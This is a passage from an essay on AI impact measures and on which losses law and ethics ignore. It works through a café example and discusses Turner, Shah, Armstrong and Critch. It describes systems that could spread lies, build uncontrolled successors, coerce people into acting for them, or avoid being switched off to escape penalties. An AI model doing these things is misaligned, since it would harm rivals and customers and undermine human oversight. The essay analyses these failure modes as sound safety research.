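On the easiest building task, the penalized system caused 27.8% of the side effects of an ordinary system without a penalty. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On a version with yellow cells appearing at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. On the removal task, it cut side effects by only about a quarter. These are strong results for a method that had no information about green cells, though it was tested on the same worlds it was trained on. Surprisingly, adding more auxiliary goals made it do worse.

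The comparison system closest to a measure that counts every change was penalized for each cell that differed from its starting value. It did well on side effects when little changed on its own, but it usually got less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually got none and wandered erratically. The main method worked at λ = 0.1, but it became more cautious at 0.5 and eventually stopped moving as λ rose further.

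In all of these worlds, the side effects were things nobody wanted, like broken vases and ruined patterns. None of the tests included a rival whose loss the system should have been free to cause.

### A price cut, a rumour and a smashed oven

In an invented example, an AI system runs a café and is trying to win customers from the café across the street. It can cut its prices, spread a false rumour that the rival's kitchen is filthy, or break in and smash the rival's oven. Each option would take the same number of customers, so each earns a task reward of 3.

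The impact measure averages changes in four auxiliary goals, which are the rival's profit, the customers' savings, the condition of the rival's oven, and the accuracy of customers' beliefs. If the system does nothing, their values are 10, 0, 5 and 5. For now, we assume the measure uses numbers taken directly from the world.

| Action | What changes | Penalty on every change | Penalty on decreases only |
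|---|---|---|---|
| Fair price cut | Profit 10 to 4, savings 0 to 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| False rumour | Profit 10 to 4, beliefs 5 to 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Smashed oven | Profit 10 to 4, oven 5 to 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The fair price cut changes profit by 6 and savings by 8, a total of 14, or 3.5 averaged over four goals. The rumour changes profit by 6 and beliefs by 3, a total of 9, or 2.25 on average. If the measure penalizes every change and β = 1, the price cut scores 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, the oven 0.25 and the rumour 0.75, so the system spreads the rumour.

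The measure penalizes the price cut most because it is the only action that benefits anyone else. The customers' savings count as impact, and they are larger than the damage to the truth or to the oven. Changing β doesn't help, because all three actions earn the same reward. At any positive β, the system prefers the rumour, which has the smallest penalty.

Naiff and Goel describe a seemingly safe way to choose β, in which the designer starts with a value so high that the system does nothing and lowers it until the system does something useful. They warn that this assumes some range of β is both safe and effective. The café has no such range, because as β falls, the rumour becomes worthwhile at about 1.33, the smashed oven at about 1.09, and the fair price cut only at about 0.86.

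The result depends on assuming that the price cut and the rumour earn equal rewards. At β = 1, the system would prefer the price cut if it earned more than 4.25 and the rumour still earned 3. But honest competition is often less profitable than lying, because a price cut lowers the margin on every cup and a rumour doesn't, so assuming equal rewards if anything favours the measure.

Penalizing only decreases works much better. The savings no longer count, so the fair price cut's penalty falls to 1.5, and any β between about 1.33 and 2 permits the cut while making both the rumour and the smashed oven worse than doing nothing. This matches the law's distinction between the three acts, and the designer did not have to tell the system anything about defamation or trespass. The drawback is the off-switch problem, since a penalty on decreases gives the system no reason to let people switch it off.

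The success also depends on the rival surviving. Suppose the price cut is deep enough to ruin her, taking her profit from 10 to 0. The penalty on the fair cut rises to 2.5, which is more than the 2.25 for a rumour that leaves her with a profit of 4. The system will cut its prices only if β is below 1.2, and will refrain from the rumour only if β is above about 1.33, so no value of β allows the fair cut and forbids the rumour.

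A rumour that also ruined her would have a penalty of 3.25, so this measure ranks the wrong above the lawful act when the rival loses the same amount either way. It can get the ranking wrong when the losses differ in size. The Gloucester schoolmasters would have had no claim even if Thomas More had taken every pupil, but a lie that lost them one pupil might have given them a claim. A court looks first at how a competitor took the customers, and considers the amount lost only after it has found a wrong. A single total cannot do this, because a large enough lawful loss will always outweigh a small wrong.

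A designer could repair the example by giving truth more weight than profit, or by leaving the rival's profit off the list. Leaving it off would remove the penalty for the fair price cut, however badly she did. But the designer would then have to decide that her oven counts and her profit does not, and a value-agnostic measure was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary. The list also omits the fact that she loses money only because customers choose to go elsewhere, which some people think is the feature that matters.

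### What the system could still do

The example misrepresents the published measures in one respect, by treating the auxiliary goals as facts about the world, such as how much profit the rival makes. Relative reachability and attainable utility instead track what the system itself could still bring about. Naiff and Goel call such measures "indexical".

In the published version, the goal concerning the rival's profit would measure the most profit the system could bring her if it tried. A price cut barely changes that number, because the system could raise its prices again tomorrow or close its café altogether. Turner and colleagues (2020) prove a limit on such changes. Suppose the system can get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of any goal can differ between the two states by at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the largest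 value possible. With the discount factor γ = 0.996 used in the 2019 tests, a change the system could undo in ten steps can change a goal's value by at most about 4% of that maximum.

So the penalty for the competition loss nearly disappears, as the designer wanted, but the penalties for the wrongs can disappear too. A system with enough money could buy the rival a new oven, so smashing the old one changes little of what the system could achieve for her. The rumour might be harder to undo, because customers who had learned of the lie would be less likely to believe the system's retraction. The rumour could then get the largest penalty of the three, but only because the system had damaged its own credibility. What the rival suffers in the meantime doesn't count unless it changes what the system could do later.

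Impact measures would hardly penalize some wrongs. The flat owners won their case against the Tate because visitors on its platform looked into their homes. A robot that turned its camera on the flats could turn it back a moment later and do everything it could do before, so its penalty would be almost zero.

The measures can also penalize the café's own earnings, which the law ignores. Money makes most goals easier to achieve, so a measure that penalizes every change will count those earnings as impact. Naiff and Goel regard this as a bonus because it discourages a system from accumulating power. But such a measure would treat money earned from better coffee the same as money earned by spreading a rumour.

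Naiff and Goel describe two more ways in which such measures can miss damage. A powerful enough system can do great harm and still keep its ability to reach other states, so the penalty on smashing an oven shrinks as the system gets richer. They also report a result by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A system can get round a penalty on increases in its own abilities by building a second system outside its control, because the penalty does not count what the second system can do. Persuading a human to act for it would have a similar effect. The law covers this last case easily, since a café owner who pays someone to smash an oven is liable himself.

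Measures based on facts about the world avoid these problems. Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein proposed one that would track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price on the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize the system if they departed from the baseline. Such a measure would count the broken oven even if the system could easily replace it. It would also count the rival's lost profit, so the problem shown in the table would return. Naiff and Goel suggest that a measure of this kind might count only the largest change in any feature. In the café example, the largest change would be 8 for the fair cut and 6 for each of the others, so the fair cut would again come out worst.

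### Value-agnostic, safe and useful

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more general objection in online discussions of an early version of Turner's method. He thought it would be hard for any impact measure to be value-agnostic, rule out every catastrophic plan, and still let the system do the things people wanted from it. He said he had not proved this, but he wanted anyone who proposed a measure to explain how it avoided the problem.

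An impact measure can keep a system safe without any information about values if the system doesn't have to be useful. It can penalize every action except doing nothing by more than any possible reward, so the system never acts and causes no catastrophes. Shah pointed out that this absurd measure met nearly all of Turner's requirements for a good one.

Shah's other example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He said that if people had cared enormously about human superiority at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Its physical effects would have been the same. A measure without information about values must give AlphaGo the same score in both cases, so it either forbids AlphaGo when it is harmless or allows it when it is a catastrophe. Shah was not writing about lawful losses, but a defeat at Go is a competition loss, and most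 people think the loser has no complaint because of their existing beliefs about games.

Turner replied that a low-impact system could beat people at Go and still leave them able to win, for instance by switching it off. He did not think people have goals that a single defeat would permanently destroy. He argued that catastrophes, unlike harmless events, ruin people's ability to achieve many different goals, so a measure can tell the two apart without being given people's actual goals. He challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome that would count as low impact. He also thought it was far too early to call the problem unsolvable, since he had worked on the method for only two months and had already used it to resolve difficulties that had seemed impossible.

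Turner also argued that his method would give the system some sensitivity to human wishes without any information about them. Being switched off changes what a system can achieve more than almost anything else. If people switch off systems that misbehave, a system that avoids large changes in what it can achieve will avoid behaviour they would disapprove of. Shah thought this might help, but that if the method relied heavily on this effect, it was really a way of learning people's values. He also worried that nearly every useful action slightly alters the chance of being switched off, so the effect could stop the system from doing anything. Turner accepted that it might be too restrictive. He later stopped using his own list of requirements as a guide and wrote that Shah's three were about right.

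Turner's argument is a reasonable defence of a safeguard against catastrophes, but it is much weaker in the café case. By his standard, a measure does not fail when it allows a bad outcome from which people can recover. A rumour that costs the rival a month's profit would therefore be acceptable, and the system would need some other reason not to lie. Turner also uses permanent loss as the sign of a catastrophe, but permanent loss is an ordinary result of competition, and even fair competition can close a business for good.

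Naiff and Goel conclude that the idea of low impact has to come from what people value. They use Armstrong's example of a system whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that over a billion years the planets will drift from their orbits. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. But they think impact may be easier to teach than values, because people who disagree about whether an invasion was good can still agree that it changed a great deal.

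This may well be true of invasions, but in the café case the rival, her customers and the owner across the street could agree on exactly how much she had lost and still disagree about whether anyone had wronged her. Naiff and Goel also suggest handling disagreement cautiously, by counting an act as high-impact if it has a high impact on anyone. When a business competes, that person would nearly always be the rival, so a system built on this rule would set its prices according to how much they hurt her.

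## Can economics or a simple rule pick out the losses that do not count?

A café system would be much easier to build if a short rule could replace the law of property, contract and tort. The rule would have to exclude the rival's lost customers and the offence people take at what their neighbours read, but still count the smashed oven and the false rumour. Ideally it would also match the law on money lost through carelessness, but that matters less because courts refuse those claims largely to limit litigation. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several such rules that do not mention rights.

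### Losses that are someone else's gain

In a passage that Cornell quotes, Posner imagines that A opens a gas station opposite B's and takes some of B's revenue. B is worse off, but A gains what B loses, so society loses nothing. Posner calls B's loss a private cost and not a social one. If A had instead destroyed B's pumps, society would have had fewer pumps. This suggests a transfer test, under which a loss counts only to the extent that nobody else gains from it.

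Economists would call A's effect on B a pecuniary externality. An externality is an effect of a decision on people who took no part in it. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) explain that a technological externality affects someone's profit or well-being directly, as smoke does, while a pecuniary externality affects other people only through prices.

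On the traditional view, the gains and losses from a pecuniary externality cancel out. Suppose a new café buys so many buns that their price rises by 10 cents. If the bakers sell 1,000 buns a day, they gain $100 a day and their customers lose $100. A few customers will switch to rolls, but if the price change is small, they lose almost nothing by switching, because they were already nearly indifferent between the two.

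The transfer test gives the right answer about the newcomer's cheaper burgers, because he and his customers together gain what the older stand's owner loses. But suppose he keeps his price at $10 and wins the same customers by telling them her meat is rotten. She loses her $4 profit on each burger and he gains $4. If the burgers are equally good, the customers lose nothing, so by the transfer test the lie is as harmless as the price cut.

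Theft is an even simpler counterexample, since a burglar who takes $100 from a drawer gains exactly what the owner loses. The standard answer comes from Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, published in 1967 and reprinted in 2008. Studies at the time had found that monopolies and tariffs, which economists normally oppose, cost society very little. Tullock replied that when a transfer is possible, people spend resources trying to win or prevent it. Burglars spend time and buy tools, householders buy locks, and taxpayers pay for police. On his account, this spending is the social cost of theft.

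Tullock's answer explains why a society would want laws against theft, but it does not explain well why a single loss counts as harm. A passer-by who pockets a wallet from a park bench has made almost no effort, and the owner objects that he has her money, not that other people will now spend more on guarding theirs. The reasoning also applies to honest rivals. If two cafés each spend $1,000 on leaflets to win the same customers, each may end up with as many as it had before. Lord Bramwell's second railway is a larger example of the same waste. Rivalry, unlike burglary, usually gives customers something better or cheaper, but this is Mill's and Holmes's argument about the general practice, and a system cannot use it to score one act.

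The transfer test also counts losses that the law ignores. When the tower at Canary Wharf interfered with people's television reception, nobody else gained the reception they lost. When picketers added to Albert Snyder's grief, nobody gained what he lost. Neither the viewers nor Snyder had a claim in law, but the test would count both losses in full.

### Lost wages and damaged roads

In 1982 Bishop used the gap between private and social loss to explain why courts refuse to compensate pure economic loss. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, illustrate his argument with a seller whose customers cannot reach him because someone has damaged a public road or similar infrastructure. The seller loses his profit, but a competitor may make the same sales and gain as much. In that case society has lost nothing beyond the cost of repairs. If the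 person who did the damage also had to pay for the lost profit, his bill would exceed the harm to society, and he would take precautions that were not worth taking.

Bishop's argument suits the delicatessen on Madison Avenue, whose customers presumably bought their sandwiches elsewhere. But the law does not sort losses by whether they are also losses to society. Gómez and Ruiz compare two employees who each lose a month's wages through someone's carelessness, one because he is hurt and the other because his workplace is destroyed. Under the usual rule only the injured employee can recover the wages, although both have lost the same thing. In 1946 an Ohio court dismissed a claim by an employee whose workplace had been damaged, while Spain's Supreme Court allowed a similar claim in 1986. If lost wages are only a transfer, because somebody else will earn the money, the injured employee should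 not recover them either. Gómez and Ruiz think Bishop's argument helps with lost sales but not much else.

Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, complained that Bishop had qualified his points so heavily that his main claim was hard to make out. He also thought Bishop had not properly separated describing the law from recommending it. As Gómez and Ruiz summarize it, Rizzo's own explanation was that the exclusion encourages people to deal with such losses by contract. A charterer who cannot sue a careless dry dock can make the shipowner promise to compensate him, and the shipowner can then sue the dock, so one lawsuit replaces several. This works for a charterer, but the delicatessen had no contract with the owner of the office tower and no reason to think of making one. Bishop later moved to a mixture of explanations.

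Bussani, Palmer and Parisi, in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, would keep the exclusion only for a "purely private economic loss", meaning one that is not also a loss to society. The charterers in *Robins* would then have a good case, because the ship was out of use and the charter had moved the loss from the owner to them. Bussani, Palmer and Parisi suggest that European courts already tend to decide this way, whatever reasons the courts give.

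The proposal requires a lot of information. If a careless driver kills a football club's best player, a court would have to find out how much of the club's lost ticket money went to other clubs. The proposal also answers a narrower question than the one the café system faces. Bishop and his successors were discussing how much a careless person should pay, so they could assume he had done something wrong and did not mean the transfer test to show it.

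### When price effects are real losses

The claim that pecuniary externalities cancel out has its own limits. The dollars may cancel, but a dollar can be worth more to the person who loses it than to the person who gains it. This would matter less if people could insure themselves against every misfortune. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, worked out a numerical example of what happens when they cannot. (Lee Hsien Loong later became prime minister of Singapore.)

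In their example, half the people produce a good called X, the other half produce Y, and everyone wants some of both. Two kinds of year are equally likely. The same effort yields twice as much X in the first kind of year as in the second, and the reverse is true of Y. Producers have to divide their effort between the two kinds of year before they know which one it will be. Because they cannot buy insurance, they protect themselves by putting about 44% of their effort into their bad year.

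If everyone reduced this share to about 40%, everyone would be better off on average because prices would change. X would be scarcer and more expensive in the X producers' bad year, so they would earn more when they were poorest. It would be cheaper in their good year, when lower earnings would hurt them less. No single producer considers this, because her output is too small to move the price. The improvement is tiny, from 1.2091 to 1.2106 on the paper's scale of expected well-being, and in its second example people take too much risk instead of too little. But both examples show that people who affect each other only through prices can end up worse off than they need to be.

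Greenwald and Stiglitz extended the point to markets where people lack information. Suppose employers cannot tell good workers from bad ones, so they care about the average quality of the people looking for work. If higher wages draw better workers into the market, every employer benefits, including those who did nothing to attract them. They concluded that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, which they say is true of practically all economies, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

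The loss to the older burger stand's owner may therefore be a real loss to society, even though the newcomer and his customers gain as many dollars as she loses. Lee and Zeckhauser mention that businesses cannot insure themselves against loss of profits. Her $4 might have paid the rent, while a customer might spend the $2 he saves on ice cream. This does not give her a claim against the newcomer, and Greenwald and Stiglitz's remedy is a tax, which does not depend on anyone having done wrong. But a designer cannot assume that a loss is unimportant just because it came through prices. To apply the transfer test properly, the system would need to know about everyone's savings, insurance and alternatives, and it would still not object to the lie.

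### Preferences about other people's lives

The usual proposal for offence is to ignore some or all of people's preferences about other people's lives. A puzzle from Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) shows why this is attractive. Sen begins with choices such as whether to have pink walls or to sleep on one's belly. Liberals think people should make these choices for themselves, even if most of their neighbours want to make them instead.

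His best-known example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their preferences:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether each person reads the book is their own business, so it is better that nobody reads it than that Prude does, and better that Lewd reads it than that nobody does. But both of them would rather Prude read it than Lewd. According to the Pareto principle, a society should follow any preference that everyone shares, so it is better that Prude reads it than that Lewd does. Econlib points out that these three judgements form a cycle. Whichever outcome the society picks, one of its principles favours a different outcome. Sen proved that no method of social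 choice can handle every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous ones, and give at least two people the final say over one choice each.

The cycle disappears if the society ignores what each of them wants the other to read. Prude does not want to read the book and Lewd does, so Lewd reads it. The only reason they agreed that Prude should read it was that both were meddling.

Several writers have proposed ignoring preferences of this kind. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi, in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams, 1982), wanted society to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but he left out antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we care about other people's preferences out of good will, and good will towards one person does not require us to help him hurt another.

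Dworkin excluded more in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of something, from external preferences, about what other people should get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their preferences would in effect count the swimmers' wishes twice.

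Harsanyi's exclusion would cover Lewd's pleasure in making Prude squirm. It might not cover Prude, who may be sincerely worried about Lewd's soul. Applying the exclusion also requires judging who has been wronged. Mrs Wainwright presumably resented the officers who strip-searched her, and the older burger stand's owner may resent the newcomer. To respect the first resentment and ignore the second, we have to know that the officers mistreated Mrs Wainwright and that the newcomer was free to do what he did.

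The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, kind or malicious, if it does not affect their own feelings. This rule excludes Prude's opinion of Lewd's reading if Prude merely disapproves. If Prude lies awake in disgust, his distress still counts, so the rule does not exclude offence that people feel.

Dworkin's version excludes Prude's preference, but it may exclude too much. Suppose a stranger secretly films a woman in her bedroom and she never finds out. She feels no distress, so Thomson's limit on distress that comes through beliefs does not apply. Her wish that he not watch is a wish about what someone else does in private, just like Prude's wish about Lewd. The obvious reply is that she has a right over her bedroom and body that Prude never had over Lewd's reading. Sen's puzzle starts from a similar claim about rights,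 that Lewd gets to decide what he reads.

Dworkin would not have minded, since he was trying to explain rights, not to do without them. He thought voters could not in practice leave out their external preferences, and that people need rights to protect them against the decisions likely to result. But excluding those preferences does not solve the problem for a designer who wants to avoid rights. It also has no effect on the other two kinds of loss, because the burger stand's owner wants an income for herself and Spartan Steel wanted to sell its alloys, and neither wish is meddlesome.

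### Physical damage and boundaries

A designer could count only physical damage instead of measuring preferences, but this rule would miss too much. It fits all three exclusions well, because a lower price, a closed road and an insult usually break nothing. But a false rumour breaks nothing either, and neither did the Tate's viewing platform or the constable who kept a man from voting in *Ashby v White*. The rule would barely restrict an AI system that mainly writes messages and makes payments. It would also count damage that people are entitled to do, such as Bradford's loss of water that Pickles was free to take.

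It is also unclear why physical damage should matter more. Gómez and Ruiz observe that people may reasonably worry more about their income than about a piece of property. They accept that most people care most about their lives, but deny that this makes wages lost through an injury more important than wages lost because a workplace burned down.

In a series of online posts in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that theories of rational choice lack a concept of boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. He defined a boundary statistically, by dividing the world into an inside, an outside and a boundary between them. Part of the boundary takes things in, as eyes and ears do, and part of it acts on the outside, as hands do. The boundary is intact if the outside affects the inside only through the part that takes things in. It has been breached if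 the state of the outside helps to predict what the inside will do next, even for someone who already knows the present state of the inside and the boundary.

A rule against crossing such boundaries would need no information about what anyone wants, and it would handle the price cut, the insult and the power cut sensibly. The rival learns of the price cut by seeing that her café is empty, and the insult reaches its target through ordinary hearing. Cutting the cable reduced the power reaching Spartan's factory through its ordinary supply, but nobody broke in. Someone who smashes the rival's oven has to get past her door, so the rule would forbid that.

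Lies also arrive through the ears. A caller who falsely tells a mother that her son has died uses the same channel as a police officer who brings true news. The café's false rumour reaches customers in the ordinary way and never enters the rival's premises. The rule would need to specify which messages are illegitimate, and the statistics do not provide a way to do so.

The definition also allows too many boundaries. A line can go around the rival's café, but it can also go around the café and its regular customers, who have more to do with one another than with the rest of the street. A price cut that draws the regulars away crosses that larger line. Medieval law gave some market holders a boundary of roughly this kind, and the Gloucester schoolmasters asked for one. The Jacques' field, on the other hand, may have had no physical barrier that could keep out snow or a mobile home. The delivery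 was a trespass because the Jacques owned the field. A designer could tell the system to use legal boundaries, but then the rule would depend on property rights.

### Losses that pass through other people's choices

The rival café loses money because its customers choose to go elsewhere, but its oven can break without any such choice. This suggests ignoring any loss that reaches someone through another person's free choice. Similarly, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when someone makes a free, deliberate and informed decision to do harm, the law usually doesn't trace that harm back to whoever acted earlier.

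The rule permits the price cut, and it can forbid the rumour, because customers who believe a lie are not making an informed choice. It is less useful for the other exclusions. Spartan's furnace stood idle, but not because of anyone's free choice, and Albert Snyder did not choose to be hurt by the signs. The rule is still the most promising one for competition, but only if an AI system can tell when a choice is free.

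In 2018, before he developed attainable utility, Turner tried to work out which effects an AI system is responsible for when people react to what it does. He assumed that the system could identify everyone who makes choices and predict perfectly what they would do. If the system acts only once, it can compare the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If it acts several times, this comparison can wrongly attribute other people's decisions to the system. In his example, the system pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. The person could not have broken the vase if the system had not moved it, so the comparison attributes that decision to the system.

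Turner's solution was to examine the system's plan one action at a time. For each action, the system works out which effects would occur only if it took that action. The method then penalizes those that actually occur by the end of the plan. A system that pushes a vase off a table and catches it therefore gets no penalty for a broken vase, even though the vase would have broken if the system had stopped halfway. The full method penalizes the system for its own effects but not for those of the person's decisions.

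The system therefore has no reason to stop people from doing what they like, but it now has a reason to act through them. If breaking the vase serves its goal, it can threaten someone into breaking it without penalty. Turner thought this was a basic trade-off rather than a flaw in his formula. Penalizing a system for everything people do in response to it gives it an incentive to stop them from acting, while exempting their reactions is safe only if nobody can corrupt them.

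One person replying to Turner questioned whether a system held responsible for people's reactions would try to control them. They argued that immobilizing people is itself an enormous effect, so such a system might instead take care not to influence them unduly. Turner said he did not know how to treat preventing people from acting as an effect without giving the system a strong incentive to offset its own actions.

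The café system faces the same trade-off. If it is penalized for how people react to what it does, each person who leaves the rival for its lower prices adds to the penalty, and it can reduce the penalty by not advertising those prices. If it is not penalized for those reactions, the price cut carries no penalty, but neither does paying a teenager to smash the oven. The rumour also carries no penalty unless the system can recognize that the customers have been deceived.

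Turner looked for a way to tell a system that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something after which a person decides to break a vase for reasons of his own. He wanted to do this without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. He worked on the problem only briefly and did not find an answer, which made him slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise one. He guessed that a better method might use something like the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the people who contributed to it.

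The Shapley value alone would not distinguish the two cases. If the vase breaks only when the gunman makes his threat and the victim obeys, the formula gives each of them half the responsibility. The rival's loss happens only if the café cuts its price and the customer switches, so the formula again gives each of them half.

Another value-free approach is to say that a threat takes away options and an offer adds them. A gunman removes the option of keeping both the vase and one's life. But lawful pressure can remove options too. In *Allen v Flood*, the union official's warning took away the employer's option of keeping both groups of workers, and it was lawful because the ironworkers were free to leave. In *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), the Lords held union officials liable for making much the same threat to an airline, because its employees had promised not to strike.

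## Do the exclusions depend on rights?

The threat in *Rookes v Barnard* was unlawful because a promise gave the airline a right that its employees not strike. The rules about boundaries and meddlesome preferences also needed an account of who has which rights. Many philosophers conclude that a lawful loss is a loss that violates nobody's right.

### Harm as a loss that is also a wrong

Feinberg built this idea into the definition of harm. His *Harm to Others* (1984) starts from Mill's harm principle, the rule that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. If "harm" means any setback to someone's interests, the principle lets the state consider forbidding almost anything, including the second burger stand. Feinberg therefore counted a setback as harm only if it also wronged the person who suffered it. For him, one person wrongs another by violating the other's right without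 a justification or an excuse.

By this definition, the older stand's owner has suffered a loss but no harm. The definition also excludes wrongs that cause no loss, and Arthur Ripstein thinks the harm principle fails in such cases. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he imagines a man who gets into a stranger's house without damaging the lock, puts his own clean sheets on her bed, takes a nap and leaves no trace. She is no worse off, but most people think that he has wronged her and that the law may forbid what he did.

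A defender of Feinberg could reply that the man has set back her interest in deciding who sleeps in her bed, but it is hard to tell that interest apart from the right itself. Another reply considers the law against trespass as a whole. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, an article on the limits of criminal law, separates the view that the state may not criminalize harmless conduct from the view that it may criminalize conduct only if doing so prevents harm. A law against secret naps could prevent harm, because people would feel less safe and buy better locks if strangers could come in whenever they did no damage. But the article rejects both views as principles of criminal law, along with the idea that the state may punish only interference with other people's sovereignty, though it finds part of the truth in each.

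Judges had long treated harmless trespass as a wrong, but not always comfortably. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a chapter of edited tort cases, reprints *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), in which a man had someone else's unfenced land in North Carolina surveyed without marking any trees. The state's supreme court held this was a trespass, but Chief Justice Ruffin added that the law infers some damage from every such entry, if only trampled grass. He seemed reluctant to admit that a wrong could be harmless.

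Ripstein replaces the harm principle with a sovereignty principle, under which each person decides how others may use her body and belongings. The man who took the nap used someone else's bed for his own purpose, but the newcomer who sells cheaper burgers uses nothing that belongs to his rival, however much she loses.

### Dworkin's antidote

Dworkin illustrates a similar view with swimmers who are each free to win but not to enter another's lane. Clayton and Stemplowska (2014) explain his reasoning in *Dignified Morality*. Dworkin thinks each person is responsible for making something of her own life. She cannot do this if other people decide what happens to her body or property, so nobody may deliberately use either without her consent. She also has to pursue things that other people want, so they must accept losing some of them to her.

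Dworkin applies this even when lives are at stake. A snake has bitten two hikers, whom Clayton and Stemplowska call Ailsa and Ben, and they run for the only vial of antidote. Ailsa is nearer and gets there first. He thinks that she may drink it and leave Ben to die, but that Ben may not kill her to get it.

Clayton and Stemplowska point out that Ailsa might have won only because her rich parents had bought her better running shoes. People who think luck should be shared would toss a coin for the vial. Dworkin does want luck shared in politics. He argues that a community should compensate citizens who are worse off because of their natural talents or family background. He thinks fellow citizens owe one another more than strangers do, because they enforce laws against one another. On this view, the older stand's owner has no complaint against the newcomer, but the state may owe her something.

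West (2010), in *Rights, Harms, and Duties*, warns that talk of rights can make people forget such losses. She was writing about constitutional rights, which Dworkin compared to trump cards that beat a community's collective goals. She observes that a trumped card is discarded, and thinks the same happens to harm that someone does while exercising a right. The victim has to absorb it, and eventually people stop noticing it. Her examples include public officials defamed by the press and workers on exploitative wages. Competition losses could easily be forgotten in the same way.

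### No right to the bridge

Benson and Stevens explain pure economic loss in terms of rights. In *The Basis for Excluding Liability for Economic Loss in Tort Law* (1995), Benson argued that a claimant must have had a right, binding on the defendant, to the thing he interfered with, and that a foreseeable loss is not enough. Stevens's *Torts and Rights* (2007) extends the argument to tort law in general, which he thinks is about violating rights, not causing loss.

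The charterers in *Robins* had a contractual right to use the ship, but it bound only the owners. Spartan Steel may have had a claim to electricity against the board, but not against the contractors. The cable belonged to the board, just as the Baltimore bridge belonged to the state of Maryland. The sugar refiner and the dockworkers depended on ships getting past the bridge, but depending on something doesn't give anyone a right to it.

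The rights-based account explains things that the fear of endless claims does not, such as why the charterers lost and why everyone injured in a careless explosion can sue. It also fits *Hedley Byrne*, if taking responsibility for advice gives the recipient a right to careful advice, much as a promise would.

The account has more trouble explaining the claims of the daughters in *White v Jones*, since the solicitors had undertaken nothing to them, and of commercial fishermen, who do not own the fish. It also has trouble explaining French law, which compensates factories in Spartan's position. A rights theorist could say that French factories have a right that English ones lack, but the only evidence for that right seems to be that French courts compensate them.

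### The circularity objection

If a right is only a name for whatever the law will protect, we cannot use rights to explain why the law protects some things and not others. A judge who tells the sugar refiner that it had no right to an open channel would then be restating that the law does not protect the refiner, without explaining why.

Felix Cohen, an American lawyer and philosopher, made this objection in *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (1935). Courts were protecting brand names on the ground that they were valuable property. Cohen argued that if every soap maker could use the word "Palmolive", it would be worth no more to each of them than a convenient shape for the bar. The name is valuable to one company because courts stop the others from using it, so its value cannot be the reason for stopping them. He called this a vicious circle, and thought it kept judges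 from asking what the protection would do for buyers and sellers. Judge Chhabria gave a similar reason for ignoring lost licence fees in *Kadrey*.

Singer finds a similar fault in the classical idea that liberty covers only acts that affect nobody else. If rights are also complete protection from harm, freedom and security can never conflict, but only because the terms are defined that way. Singer quotes a fable of Abraham Lincoln's in which a shepherd drives a wolf from a sheep's throat. The sheep thanks him as its liberator, and the wolf calls him the destroyer of liberty. Someone who says that the sheep has a right and the wolf does not takes the sheep's side without giving a reason.

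According to Singer, some classical writers made matters worse by presenting the application of their definitions as logic when it was politics. Later in the nineteenth century, Henry Terry, Holmes and John Salmond began to include lawful losses in their descriptions of the law. They recognized that the law leaves some interests unprotected and protects others only in part. Once theorists admitted this, they could no longer say that rights protect people from harm in general, and Hohfeld concluded that rights do not do this. Singer thought that nobody, including Hohfeld, had yet offered a satisfactory replacement for the theory Hohfeld destroyed.

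Ripstein has a good answer to Cohen about bodies and belongings. A woman's right to her house gives her control over it before anyone wrongs her. She can invite people in, keep them out, rent the house or sell it, and a stranger can find out whose house it is without knowing which losses a court would compensate. The rule against napping in her bed follows from this control, so it doesn't merely restate the remedy.

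This answer works less well where the limits of ownership are unclear. English and American law differ over whether a householder can acquire a right to daylight, though householders in both countries control their houses in the same sense. Control over a house also does not settle whether the owner can object to smells, lost television reception or people looking in. In *Hunter*, Lord Goff distinguished things that come onto the land from things that merely get in the way, which settles the first two. It does not settle the third, because visitors to the Tate's viewing platform looked into the flats but nothing physical came onto the owners' property. In cases like these, judges seem to decide first what neighbours should have to put up with, and the right follows from that decision.

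### A grievance without a right

Molina (2026), in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, uses the name "wrongs-entail-rights" for the thesis that anyone who wrongs a person violates one of her rights. Its supporters include Blackstone, Holmes and Cardozo. Cardozo wrote in 1928 that "the commission of a wrong imports the violation of a right". Cornell thinks competition shows the thesis is false.

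He first argues that a business can be personally wronged when a rival misbehaves. A person who has been wronged can resent it on her own behalf and ask for an apology or compensation. Tax evasion is also wrong, and other people may be indignant about it, but no single taxpayer can demand an apology.

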